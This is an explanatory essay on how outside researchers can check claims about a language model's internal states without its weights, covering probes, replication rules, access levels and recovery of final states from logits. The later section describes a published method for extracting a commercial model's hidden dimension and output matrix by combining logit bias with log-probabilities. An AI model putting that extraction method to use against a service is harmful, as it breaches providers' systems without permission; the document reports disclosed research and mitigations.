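# Replicating findings about a language model's internal states without its weights or training data

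## Internal states, replication and levels of access

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes the probability that each entry in a fixed vocabulary comes next. In doing so, it produces many intermediate results, lists of numbers called activations, which together make up the model's internal state. Whoever runs a model can record its activations, and companies and academic groups publish findings about them, for instance that they already contain an answer the model has not yet given. Checking such a finding normally requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine what it computes from a given input. Outsiders rarely have a commercial model's weights or training data, so they have to work from its outputs, any records the developer provides, and other models whose weights are public.

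For example, Laboratory A might report that when its model reasons in writing before answering a yes-or-no question, the answer is fixed in the model's activations several tokens (words or pieces of words) before it appears in the text. Laboratory B wants to check this finding, but it doesn't have the weights and can only send the model text and read its replies.

In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model with public weights, on tasks such as deciding whether the sum of four numbers is even. The prompt required several lines of text before a final verdict. At each token before the verdict, they took the log-probability of a "yes" ending minus that of a "no" ending. They dated the commitment to the first token at which this difference favoured the eventual verdict, was at least 2 in size (about 88% confidence) and never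 flipped afterwards. This point came on average 17 to 31 tokens before the answer was readable, depending on the version of the task. The preference tracked the model's eventual answer, whether or not that answer was correct. A linear function of one middle layer's activations estimated the difference with correlations around 0.95.

Anyone with a suitable computer can repeat that work. B's difficulty is that A's model is closed.

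### From text to the next token

Nearly all current language models are transformers, and one run of a transformer over a text is a forward pass. A tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, and the model looks up a starting vector for each. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which lets a position draw information from earlier positions but never from later ones, and a feed-forward part, which works on each position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector that it receives. As *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* sets it out, each adds its own contribution:

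h(ℓ) = h(ℓ−1) + attention(ℓ) + feed-forward(ℓ)

Here h(ℓ) is the vector at one token position after layer ℓ. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), this running sum is called the residual stream because each layer adds to its input rather than replacing it. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes the stream at any depth as the starting vector plus everything the layers so far have added to it.

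When researchers say that "the activations" carry an answer, they often mean the residual stream after one layer at one token. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026), a typical example, recorded the stream at the colon that ends "Let's think step by step:", before the model had produced any reasoning. It averaged the vectors from examples that later ended in "yes", did the same for "no", and subtracted the "no" average from the "yes" average. The resulting direction is a simple probe, a small classifier that reads a property from activations. The more closely a new vector lines up with this direction, the more the probe favours "yes".

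After the last layer, the model normalises the vector at the final position and multiplies it by a matrix with one row per vocabulary entry (*A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026)). The results are raw scores, called logits. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example with a two-number state and a vocabulary of four. The final vector is (1.0, 0.5) and the row for the first entry is (2.0, 1.0), so that entry's logit is 2.0 × 1.0 + 1.0 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other three logits are 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each and dividing by the total, which gives 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019. Because logits are computed so simply from the final state, they can be used to partly recover it, but not the states of earlier layers.

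The next step is to pick a token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable one, while sampling draws at random in proportion to the probabilities, so it picks the first entry about 64% of the time. The program then appends the chosen token to the text and repeats the cycle.

### Change across layers and change across tokens

The phrase "internal-state dynamics" can refer to how the residual stream changes from layer to layer at a single token, or from token to token at a single layer as the text grows. Zhang and colleagues use the same distinction to separate their work from "lens" methods, which decode a provisional prediction at each layer of one forward pass. A's claim is about changes across tokens. This helps B, because output probabilities are available, at least in principle, at every token, but not partway through a forward pass.

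Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested probes across token positions and layers in Qwen3.5-4B, using synthetic puzzles with several candidate answers. At the last layer, a probe for the final answer was right 18% of the time, which is chance level, sixteen tokens before the model first wrote that answer in its conclusion. It was right 39% of the time four tokens before and 86% one token before. This rise could reflect the model settling on an answer or only the name it was about to write. At the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, a probe for the upcoming name was right 97% of the time, while a probe for the eventual answer was right 22% of the time, against a chance level of 19%. Neither the upcoming name nor the eventual answer was readable at layer 16, and only the upcoming name was readable from layer 20 onward.

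A probe can appear to detect a decision when it is only detecting the next word. It is unclear how often this happens. In another model, Qwen3-8B with its reasoning mode on, Han and colleagues could read the final answer much more strongly than the next mention. The two experiments differed in model, task, token positions and probe, and they do not claim to know which difference mattered. For A and B, the results imply only that A's probe could work exactly as reported even if the model had not decided anything.

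### The prefix fixes the state

The prefix is everything the model has processed so far: instructions, the user's text, and the tokens already generated. With the weights fixed, the prefix determines the internal state. Hydari and Iqbal explain that a forward pass consists of multiplications, sums and other fixed operations, and that dropout, a random element of training, is switched off in normal use. Chance enters when the decoder picks a token, and it affects later states only through that token.

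If A publishes a full transcript and B submits exactly those tokens to the same model, the model passes through the same internal states again. B cannot read those states because they are on A's machines, but B can change one word of the prefix and see how the output changes.

The same model can produce slightly different internal states for the same text because of rounding. Computers store numbers to limited precision, so (a + b) + c can differ slightly from a + (b + c). Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains how the batch size changes the order in which the processor adds numbers. Khatri (2026), in *Same Probe, Different Numbers*, measured the effect in three models with 4 to 8 billion weights. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, changing only the batch size changed the activations for identical text by about 1% in the two larger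 models and half that in the smallest. Across all the changes of batch size and format that Khatri tried, only 0.076% of the probes' verdicts on the prompt changed. In 32-bit arithmetic, practically all prompt activations in the two larger models were identical to the last bit.

Generated text is harder to reproduce, because a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen, and the texts differ from there on. In bfloat16, the change of batch size made 25% of runs diverge by the twentieth token, even with greedy decoding. Probe verdicts at that token differed in 12.9% of cases where the text had diverged and in about 0.15% where it had not. Khatri's batches were small by commercial standards, so these figures may not apply to a large service. Two papers on checking what a server computes suggest that large services have the problem too. *Verifying LLM Inference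 to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) reports that thousands of fixed-seed completions from OpenAI's interface still diverged at a small number of token positions. According to *DiFR* (2025), special software can make reruns match exactly on one fixed set-up, but real services mix hardware and software. B should therefore feed A's transcript back in, if the interface accepts a partly written answer, rather than ask the model to generate it again.

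The larger obstacle is that B may not control the whole prefix. A commercial service commonly puts its own instructions (the system prompt) before the user's text, and it may add retrieved documents or tool descriptions. Some models also generate reasoning that the user never sees, which becomes part of the prefix too. If a hidden system prompt stays constant, B cannot recreate the state that A measured, but can still compare two of its own inputs under the same unknown instructions. Hidden reasoning is a bigger problem because it varies with the input and, under sampling, from one run to the next, so B no longer knows what text came just before the answer. All of this also assumes that the weights stay fixed, and if the developer updates the model without changing its name, B is studying a different model from the one A measured.

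### Kinds of replication

People use "replication" loosely, so B needs three terms. The first, reproduction, means running the same analysis on the same data. If A shares its recorded activations and code, and B gets the same figures from them, B has reproduced the result. Khatri did this in-house by repeating all the probe training and testing on the stored activations, and the scores matched in all 7,776 pairs. This rules out some accidents in the calculation but doesn't show whether other example texts would have given the same answer.

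For that, B needs a direct replication, which repeats the measurement on the same model with new data. A conceptual replication tests the same claim on a different model. Han and colleagues did this successfully when they moved their puzzle experiment from Qwen3.5-4B to Llama-3.1-8B, where the upcoming name again beat the final answer by a wide margin. Their Qwen3-8B result shows the weakness of conceptual replication. When the outcome differs and several things have changed at once, nobody can tell whether the original claim was wrong or true only of the original model.

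Whether a replication succeeds also depends on whether the original claim was about a pattern or exact numbers. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (2026) describes a rerun of another group's probe for whether a model has worked out an answer before it starts its written reasoning. The earlier group read an intermediate result correctly 50.5% of the time and the final answer 17.9% of the time, while the rerun got 64% and 32%. The rerun reproduced the pattern, with the final answer much harder to read in advance than the intermediate result, but not the numbers.

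### What an outsider may see

Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, sort access into kinds that have become the usual vocabulary. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, adopt these terms for models and add a graded list of the information that a developer might disclose. Applied to B, they come to this:

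| Access | What B gets | What B can do about A's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Replies to inputs of its choice | Test the patterns in outputs that the claim predicts |
| Grey-box | Some internal quantities as well, such as log-probabilities or activations | Track the model's preference token by token, or fit probes |
| White-box | The whole model: weights, activations, gradients, further training | Repeat the measurement, and alter activations to see what they cause |
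| Outside-the-box | Training data, code, documentation, deployment details | Look for where the behaviour came from |

Casper and colleagues also describe "de facto white-box" access, in which an outsider can run any procedure on the model through an interface but cannot copy the weights. They class this as a very light form of grey-box access. It would give B nearly everything in the third row, so B could lack the weights and still experiment on the model.

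The boundaries between levels of access are not firm. Casper and colleagues say further training needs at least de facto white-box access, while Charnock and colleagues count training on the outsider's own data as grey-box. Charnock and colleagues also put a model's raw written reasoning under black-box access but the system prompt under information about deployment, although both are part of the prefix. B can therefore have full black-box access and still not know what text the model processed.

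Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that most outside assessments rely on public information and public products. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that no external evaluator had yet tried white-box access on a closed model. They propose three levels of access and include activations only at the third, which they present as going beyond the state of the art. Researchers disagree about whether black-box access is enough for an audit. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends it as the necessary minimum, while Casper and colleagues argue in their title that it falls short.

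Exported activations, meaning vectors that A records and hands to B as data, are grey-box access on either scheme. If "black-box replication" means anything done without the weights, it covers two quite different situations. When B can only query the model, it chooses every input but sees no internal states. A file of activations lets B see internal states, but unless A takes requests, A has chosen the texts, layers and token positions, and B has to trust that the activations came from the model in question. B could use such a file to look for the confusion that Han and colleagues found, provided it includes activations from the tokens just before the model names a wrong candidate.

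Neither situation lets B change an activation and observe the effect, which B would need to do to test a claim by A that the settled state *causes* the answer. Having the weights does not guarantee that such an intervention will work. Zhang and colleagues could raise or lower their yes-or-no difference by altering activations but could not reliably flip the model's subsequent answer, and Han and colleagues' interventions failed their own validity checks.

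## Stating the claim so that an outsider can test it

Laboratory A's claim that its model "settles early" is too vague to test. It might describe the model's text, what a probe can decode from the activations, or what causes the model's answers. Before Laboratory B collects data, the two laboratories should agree on which claim they mean and which results would count against it.

### Six kinds of claim

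In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often gather evidence for one kind of claim and then state a stronger one. They sort claims using the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three-step ladder. An associational claim is that two things go together. An interventional claim is that changing one changes the other. A counterfactual claim is that changing one would have changed the other in a particular case. Evidence for a claim on one step does not support a claim on the next step up.

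For example, if a probe can tell from a layer's activations whether the model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is readable from that layer, but not that the layer computes it, because something in an earlier layer could produce both the readable signal and the refusal. If altering the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may report that effect for the prompts they tested, but not claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism.

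The ladder puts a pattern in outputs and a pattern in activations on the same step, although B may have access to only one of them. Dividing claims into six kinds suits an outsider better. The table states A's claim as each kind, using an invented figure of ten tokens.

| Kind of claim | "Settles early" in this form | Least access needed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output pattern | From ten tokens before the final answer, the model's probabilities favour that answer and never switch | Black-box for patterns in the text alone; log-probabilities for this one | The preference keeps switching until the answer appears |
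| Response to changed inputs | If B cuts the reasoning ten tokens early and demands an answer, it matches the one the model would have given | Black-box, if the interface accepts partly written replies | Forced answers match no more often than answers shuffled between transcripts |
| Information readable from activations | Ten tokens early, a probe predicts the answer better than an agreed reader of the text so far | Activations at that token, with the transcripts | The probe does no better than the text reader, or fails on new questions |
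| Trajectory of activations | The activations move into a "yes" or "no" region and stay there for the last ten tokens | Activations at every token in that stretch | They keep crossing over, or position in the reply explains the movement |
| Causal role | Changing the settled state changes the answer | White-box or de facto white-box | The answer stays the same, although a control shows that the edit took effect |
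| Origin in training | The model settles early because its training rewarded short reasoning | Training records, or the means to train comparison models | Models trained without that reward settle just as early |

The rows are ordered from least to most demanding, but a claim does not always imply the one above it. Activations could contain the answer well before the output probabilities favour it, so A's probe result may still be right even if B finds no early preference in the outputs.

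### Wording a claim about outputs

Zhang and colleagues' measure shows how exact an output claim has to be. They score a possible ending y, made of tokens y₁ to y_T, by adding up the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prefix and the tokens before it:

S(y) = Σ log p(yₜ | prefix, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

The yes-minus-no difference is δ = S(yes) − S(no), and the "lead" is the number of tokens from the point where δ settles to the point where a program can read the answer.

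B would have to copy several choices, because the score depends on which phrasings count as "yes" and the settling point depends on the threshold for δ. Zhang and colleagues found that a higher threshold delayed the settling point, though the lead stayed positive in every version of the task. The lead was also positive, but shorter, in a stricter rerun where the program could read every reply. It is therefore safer to give an outsider the claim that the lead is positive than the claim that it is 17 tokens.

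Under greedy decoding, a model that resumes from the middle of its own transcript writes the same ending again. B could cut a transcript anywhere and get the same answer each time, but because this test cannot fail, it would show only that greedy decoding is deterministic.

Forcing the model to answer immediately avoids that problem. In *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later*, Datta, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the reasoning of Qwen3 models after each sentence, added the end-of-reasoning marker and the opening words of an answer, and recorded what the model answered. Qwen3-4B's forced answer changed at some point in only 32% of queries. After the last change, the model wrote another 760 tokens on average.

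Those averages cover four kinds of task. When the model had to choose a software tool, its answer almost never changed, while in about half of the multiple-choice questions it changed at least once. B would get a different figure from a different mix of tasks. In multiple-choice and numerical questions, Datta and colleagues also found about three brief flips per transcript, in which the answer changed and soon changed back. They treat these as noise, and their smoothing accepts a new answer only after it has held for a set number of sentences. A's claim has to include that number, because it affects when the model counts as settled. If a question is easy enough for the model to answer correctly without reasoning, the model's answer may never change, whatever effect reasoning has on harder questions.

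### Wording a claim about activations

A probe that predicts the answer is of little interest if a reader could predict it equally well from the text so far. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* shows how much depends on the choice of reader. The author of *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) studied models that pass a text through the same layers several times, and fixed the detector and every threshold before generating any data. The probe read the activations 48 tokens into the reasoning, in replies that had not yet stated an answer, and predicted whether the eventual answer would be correct. Its AUROC was 0.758. (AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct reply scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing gives 0.5.)

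The author concluded that, across questions, the activations did not beat every method of reading the visible text. They beat a probe on surface features, which scored 0.515, by an estimated 0.243, with an interval from 0.129 to 0.365. But a fine-tuned language model did better than that probe. The sample was also unbalanced, with only 45 incorrect answers among 412.

A trajectory claim is also difficult to test because, when a reply has a set format, the activations change as the model works through the format, whatever answer it gives. Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to split a summary of the activations into one part that predicts δ and another that predicts position in the reply. The split persisted across several random seeds and collapsed when they shuffled the corresponding labels, so position alone did not explain their result.

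The wording of the prompt also matters. When Zhang and colleagues trained their linear readout of δ on other versions of the task and tested it on a reworded prompt, its correlation with the true value fell from about 0.95 to about 0.4. So if B rewords A's prompt, applies A's original probe and gets a poor result, B cannot conclude that the model does not settle early.

### Wording a claim about causes

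Activation patching is a common test of whether an internal state has a causal role. Researchers copy the state from one run of a model into another and see whether the output changes. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies this method to 25 tasks without changing the model's weights. Joshi and colleagues compare relying on observation alone to trying to tell a magnetised iron filing from an ordinary one by looking at it or weighing it, when only a magnet reveals the difference.

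An intervention test is necessary because a model may not use information that a probe can read. *Copied, Mixed or Computed?* covers problems with an intermediate value. When the model answered without written reasoning, a probe just before the answer read that value correctly 74% of the time. The researchers then intervened on the directions carrying the value, after removing any overlap with the answer and with a copied digit. This had the effect they were testing for in only 3% of cases, compared with 46% when they intervened on the answer's directions.

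### A rule fixed in advance

Whether data count as a successful replication can depend on the rule used to judge them. *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), a report from the US National Academies, lists two analyses of a project that repeated 100 psychology studies. In the first, 36% of the repeats gave statistically significant results. The second counted a study as replicated if the original effect lay within an estimated 95% interval from the repeat, and 77% passed.

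The National Academies advise against judging a replication by whether both studies are statistically significant. With the usual cut-off of 0.05, a study with a p-value of 0.049 and a repeat with 0.051 would count as disagreeing, although the p-values are nearly identical. A repeat with 0.03 would count as agreeing, even if its result were further from the original. The Academies recommend first deciding what has to match, such as the direction or size of an effect, and then considering how close the results are and how uncertain each one is.

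Suppose laboratory A reports that when a model was forced to answer ten tokens early, its answer matched its final answer in 90% of transcripts. To test this claim, laboratory B needs the effect size, which is the 90%, and a margin of equivalence, which is the largest shortfall that still counts as the same result. If the laboratories agree on a margin of 15 points, B must find a match rate of at least 75% to replicate the result.

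The noise floor is the score B would get if there were nothing to find. B can estimate it by pairing each forced answer with the final answer from another transcript chosen at random. If "yes" and "no" are equally common, about half of these pairs will match by chance, so the floor is 50%.

The noise ceiling is how often the model reaches the same final answer when B samples two full continuations from the same cut. If the two answers agree only 80% of the time, a forced answer as good as another full continuation would also match only about 80% of the time.

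B then calculates a 95% interval for its own result. The verdict is "replicated" if the whole interval is above 75%, "not replicated" if the whole interval is below 75%, and "not tested" if the interval includes 75%. The verdict is also "not tested" if the experiment breaks down, for instance because the service rejects partly written replies or the ceiling is below 75%.

If B finds 88 matches in 100 transcripts, the interval is 80% to 93%, and the claim replicates. If B finds 65 in 100, the interval is 55% to 74%, and the claim does not replicate, although the result is clearly above the floor. This result would have replicated a weaker claim that forced answers beat chance. If B finds 17 in 20, the rate of 85% is close to A's, but the interval of 64% to 95% is too wide to test the claim. If A's own figure came from a small sample, B should instead put the interval around the difference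 between the two rates.

The National Academies suggest a similar scheme, with a high threshold of similarity for replication, a low one for non-replication and an "indeterminate" zone between them. They warn that a small study may be able to produce only indeterminate results.

### A published example

In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) wrote the grading rules for each of ten experiments before the first call to the model. The study repeats work by Takehi and colleagues, who gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the weights of small neural networks as text and asked it what the networks did, how to repair them and how to write new ones. Kundu asked Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 similar questions. Claude had the weights of the networks it examined, so the study does not show what an outsider could do without weights, but an outsider can still borrow the form of its rules.

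In one experiment, Claude received the middle layers of three small language models, trained on Python code, English and romaji (Japanese in Latin letters). It had to name the training language and find the attention heads, units within the attention part of a layer, that copy earlier text. For the original result to count as replicated, Claude had to meet all of these conditions:

- name the language correctly in at least seven of nine runs, and in at least two of three for each language;
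- average at least 0.67 on F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed heads and wrongly named ones;
- pick the strongest head in at least two-thirds of attempts for at least two languages.

The verdict would be "partial" if Claude passed on language but failed a condition on heads, or the reverse. In the end, Kundu had budget for 15 runs, and Claude answered "English" in all of them. It included the right copying head every time and its average F1 was 0.70, so the verdict was "partial".

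Claude would have scored five out of five if Kundu had tested only the English model. The condition on each language showed that Claude was guessing English by default. Because the training language is part of a model's origin, the result also suggests that having the weights may not be enough to establish where a model's behaviour came from.

"Partial" was a poor label in another experiment. Astra had failed to tell from weights alone which of two models had learned to agree with whatever the user suggested, but it succeeded with a tool that displayed attention patterns. Claude succeeded in six of six runs both with the tool and without it. This result was also "partial" under the rule because it differed from the original pattern, even though Claude had done better. B can avoid the ambiguity by giving each part of a claim its own verdict.

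Kundu also set a numerical threshold for replication. Astra had edited a small model's weights and raised its score on 500 maths problems by 40.2 points. Kundu required a gain of at least 20 points, about half of that, with a 95% interval that excluded zero. Claude's edit gained 51.4 points, with an interval from 47.9 to 55.0, so the improvement replicated. But Astra removed a direction from the model's internal state, while Claude altered the output stage, and 28% of the gain came from a change equivalent to sampling more randomly. A claim that removing the internal direction caused the improvement would have needed a separate test.

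For a second model, which Astra had been unable to improve, Kundu would accept either a gain below 2 points or an interval that included zero. This criterion is too lenient because a small experiment gives a wide interval, which will often include zero even if the true gain is not zero. A stricter test would set an equivalence margin, requiring the whole interval to lie within 2 points of zero. Kundu's result, a change of −0.8 points with an interval from −1.9 to 0.2, also passes this test.

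An experiment can be badly designed even if its rules are fixed in advance. In an experiment on networks trained for four control tasks, Kundu padded the networks' inputs and outputs to a common size so that the size would not reveal the task. But the common size was the natural size for LunarLander, one of the four tasks, and Claude answered "LunarLander" in 26 of 28 attempts. Kundu also kept the rules in the project's own files, so readers have to trust that they were written in advance. B could avoid this problem by depositing its rules with a third party.

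### How many trials B needs

Suppose B inserts a misleading hint into the model's reasoning, before A's supposed settling point in some transcripts and after it in others. If the model has settled, late hints should change the answer less often. To tell a rate of 20% from a rate of 5%, B can use the standard formula for the number of trials in each group, or arm:

n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

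Here p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5%, counting errors in both directions, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of this size (80% power). With rates of 0.20 and 0.05, the numerator is about 1.69 and the denominator is 0.0225, so B needs about 75 trials per arm. Correcting the formula for small counts raises this to 88. Distinguishing rates of 0.10 and 0.05 would take about 435 trials per arm.

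B may also see no successes at all. If the true rate were 20%, the chance of 14 failures in a row would be 0.8¹⁴, or 4.4%, so this result excludes a rate of 20% or more at the 5% level (one-sided). It does not exclude a rate of 10%, which would produce no successes in 14 trials 23% of the time. To exclude a rate of 1%, B needs about 300 trials without a success.

These calculations assume that the trials are independent. Zhang and colleagues scored 4,137 token positions in their main task, but these all came from 96 transcripts, so they calculated their intervals by resampling whole transcripts. In Kundu's test for the agreeable model, the probability of guessing right on all six runs is 1.6%. But the six runs covered only three pairs of models, and both runs on a pair pointed to the same place in the network. If each pair counts once, the probability is 12.5%.

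### What a failed replication shows

According to the National Academies, a single replication attempt cannot prove a claim right or wrong, whether it succeeds or fails. Failures can come from chance, natural variability, poor research practice, an unknown effect, or variables that the researchers could not control. For B, those variables include a hidden system prompt or an unannounced change to the model's weights. If B suspects either, it should investigate before treating "not replicated" as evidence against A.

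A successful replication can repeat the original mistake. If A's probe detects only the next word, as in Han and colleagues' puzzles, B could apply it to new transcripts from the same model and get the same numbers, and both laboratories would be wrong about what they had measured.

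## What outputs and token probabilities reveal about internal states

How much Laboratory B can learn about internal states from outputs depends on what the service returns, which might be the logit of every vocabulary entry, the log-probabilities of a few likely tokens, or only text. B can work out the model's last internal state almost completely from full logits. If the service returns only text, B has to estimate probabilities by sending the same prompt many times.

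### Recovering the final state from full logits

Call the model's normalised final vector z, with h numbers, and the matrix that converts it into logits W, with one row per vocabulary entry. The list of logits ℓ is then

ℓ = Wz

W is the same for every prompt, so only z changes. The vocabulary is much larger than h. The LLaMA models of 2023, for instance, had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and an h between 4,096 and 8,192. A few thousand numbers therefore determine all 32,000 logits. Once B has collected h independent lists of logits, every further list is a weighted sum of those.

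The table shows a toy model with five tokens and a two-dimensional state. B sees only the logits.

| | Row of W (hidden) | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State z (hidden) | | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (2, 1) | (1, 2) |
| Logit of "yes" | (2, 0) | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Logit of "no" | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Logit of "maybe" | (−1, 1) | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Logit of "the" | (−1, −1) | −2 | −1 | −3 | −3 |
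| Logit of "so" | (0, −1) | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The list for prompt 3 is the sum of the lists for prompts 1 and 2. The list for prompt 4 is twice the list for prompt 1 minus the list for prompt 2. Two lists are enough to build all four, so B can conclude that the model uses two dimensions.

B can now use the lists for prompts 1 and 2 as the two columns of its own output matrix. B then describes each prompt by how much of each column is needed to produce that prompt's list, which gives the coordinates (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, −1). Multiplying B's matrix by these coordinates reproduces every logit in the table.

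One fixed matrix G, with rows (1, 1) and (1, 0), turns each of B's coordinate vectors into the true state. For prompt 4, it turns (2, −1) into (1, 2). B cannot find G from the logits, because every invertible G gives the same logits. If z is the true state, B's version is u = G⁻¹z and B's matrix is WG, so their product is WGG⁻¹z = Wz.

B doesn't need to know G to train a linear probe. Any weighted sum of the numbers in z is also a weighted sum of the numbers in u, so if a linear probe can read the model's eventual answer from the final state, B can train one that reads it from u. But G changes lengths and angles. The true states for prompts 1 and 2 are 45° apart, while B's versions are 90° apart. B therefore cannot use A's probe, whose direction is expressed in A's coordinates. B also cannot rely on a method that scores vectors by how closely they align with an average, like the probe in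 *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*.

Services that return probabilities usually give log-probabilities rather than logits, but B loses almost no information as a result. For prompt 1 the log-probabilities are −0.45, −1.45, −2.45, −4.45 and −3.45, each 2.45 below its logit. If B subtracts their average from each, it recovers the logits 2, 1, 0, −2 and −1. In a real model the logits may not average zero. B would then recover each logit minus the average logit, and these values are still a linear function of z.

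### One difference of log-probabilities

If B can see the log-probabilities of just two tokens, a and b, it already has an exact measurement of the final state along one direction. Each log-probability is the token's logit minus the logarithm of the softmax total. The total is the same for both tokens, so it cancels:

log p(a) − log p(b) = (w_a − w_b) · z

Here w_a and w_b are the two tokens' rows in W, and the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The dot product is the projection of z on the direction w_a − w_b, multiplied by the length of w_a − w_b. In the toy model, the direction for "yes" minus "no" is (2, −1), and the differences for the four prompts are 1, 2, 3 and 0. The last is 0 because "yes" and "no" are equally likely after prompt 4.

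This log-odds difference is in effect a linear probe on the final state. B didn't train the probe, so it can't have overfitted to a small set of examples. The difference also doesn't depend on G, so it is convenient for comparing a closed model with an open one.

Zhang and colleagues' δ is a difference of this kind, but it combines several final states when an ending has several tokens. It reduces to a single projection only if "yes" and "no" are one token each and the model is about to write one of them. Midway through a sentence of reasoning, both words may be very unlikely, and the difference between them may have little to do with the eventual answer. B therefore has to append an answer prompt before measuring.

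### What researchers recovered from commercial models

Carlini, Paleka and colleagues applied this algebra to commercial services in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), and Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta did so at about the same time in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024). At the time, OpenAI's interface returned log-probabilities for only the five most likely tokens, but it also let users add a number, called a logit bias, to the logits of tokens they chose. Adding a large bias to four unlikely tokens pushed them into the top five, alongside the token that was already most likely. The researchers subtracted the most likely token's log-probability from each of the other four, then subtracted the known bias, which gave them four logits relative to the most likely token's. They repeated this until they had covered the vocabulary.

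For a vocabulary of 100,000, Finlayson and colleagues estimate that each complete list takes 25,000 calls. Once the user has collected h independent lists, a new list takes far fewer calls, because h of its logits determine the rest. In the toy model, suppose a fifth prompt gives "yes" a logit of 0 and "no" a logit of 1. The only coordinates in B's system that fit are (1, −1), so the other logits must be 1, −1 and −1. For a real model with h = 4,096, this method reduces the number of calls per list to about 800.

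Carlini and colleagues stacked the lists into a matrix and computed its singular values, which measure how much the lists vary along each of a set of perpendicular directions. With exact arithmetic, all but h of these values would be zero. Rounding leaves the rest slightly above zero, so they estimated h by looking for the place where the values suddenly drop. For five of six open models, the estimate was within one of the true dimension. The method can miss dimensions that a model hardly uses. GPT-2 Small has 768 dimensions but appeared to have 757, because its final states hardly varied in the other eleven directions and, at the default precision, that variation was lost in the rounding error.

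OpenAI let Carlini and colleagues test five of its models and confirmed that they had found the right dimension for all five. The dimension was 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. They agreed not to publish the figures for two versions of gpt-3.5-turbo. They also recovered all of W, up to the unknown G, for ada at a cost of $4 and for babbage at $12. They estimated that doing the same for the two gpt-3.5-turbo models would cost $2,000 and $8,000.

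Finlayson and colleagues collected nearly 6,000 complete lists from gpt-3.5-turbo. The singular values dropped between the 4,600th and the 4,650th. They guessed that the true dimension was 4,096, because developers usually choose powers of two and because corrupted lists can add dimensions but not remove them. This guess is plausible, and if it is right, an outsider's estimate on a live service can be off by more than 10%. OpenAI's interface also returned slightly different probabilities when they repeated a query. They treated this variation as a choice among a few fixed versions of the output, and told the versions apart by leaving two tokens unbiased and checking the difference between their log-probabilities.

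B might also use repeated measurements to check whether the model has changed. Finlayson and colleagues call the space of possible logit lists the model's image. If the logits for a fixed prompt change but the image stays the same, they suggest that the provider has changed a hidden prompt or retrained only part of the model. If the image changes too, the provider has probably retrained the whole model. They tested the idea on saved training stages of a small open model, where a list from one stage fitted that stage's image and not those of its neighbours. (The same property can help an outsider check exported data.)

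Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies about their method in December 2023. According to the post that accompanied their paper, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Google changed its interface after the standard 90 days, and OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024. Both restricted queries that combine a logit bias with log-probabilities. Anthropic had never offered a logit bias, so the method didn't work on its models. The restrictions made the method more expensive, but a user who can set a bias can still find logits by adjusting it until the model's choice of token changes. The best such method in the paper took about 3.7 queries per logit.

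Finlayson and colleagues argued that providers should leave this kind of access open because it lets customers audit the models they pay for. A provider that disagreed could also disguise its model's dimension. Carlini and colleagues made GPT-2 Small appear to have 1,024 dimensions by adding columns to W and feeding them random noise.

None of this gives access to the earlier layers. In their post, they explain that the method relies on the last step being linear, and that a single non-linear operation stops it from working. This is a serious limitation for a claim like A's, which may concern a middle layer, as Zhang and colleagues' readout did.

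### Histories and futures

The final state at one position only has to determine the next token. Two unfinished arguments might both continue with "therefore", with nearly the same probabilities for every other token, and then reach opposite answers. To distinguish them, B has to examine the outputs at later positions.

*Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025) arranges a model's logits in a large matrix. Each row corresponds to a history, which is a text the model has processed. Each column pairs a future, which is a possible continuation, with a token that might come after it. The entry is that token's logit after the history and the future, minus the average logit over the vocabulary. A history's row therefore records how the model would respond to every continuation in the set.

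Forced answering uses the same idea on a small scale. When B cuts a transcript short and appends "The answer is", the shortened transcript is a history, the appended words are a future, and the logits of "yes" and "no" are two entries in the row.

Golowich and colleagues asked whether a few rows could generate all the others, as two lists did in the toy model. The size of the final state does not determine the answer. Even if every list of logits were a multiple of one fixed list, the multiple could vary unpredictably between pairings of history and future. The large matrix could then have as many independent rows as there are histories. A low rank (the number of independent rows) would therefore be a discovery about trained models, not a consequence of the shape of W.

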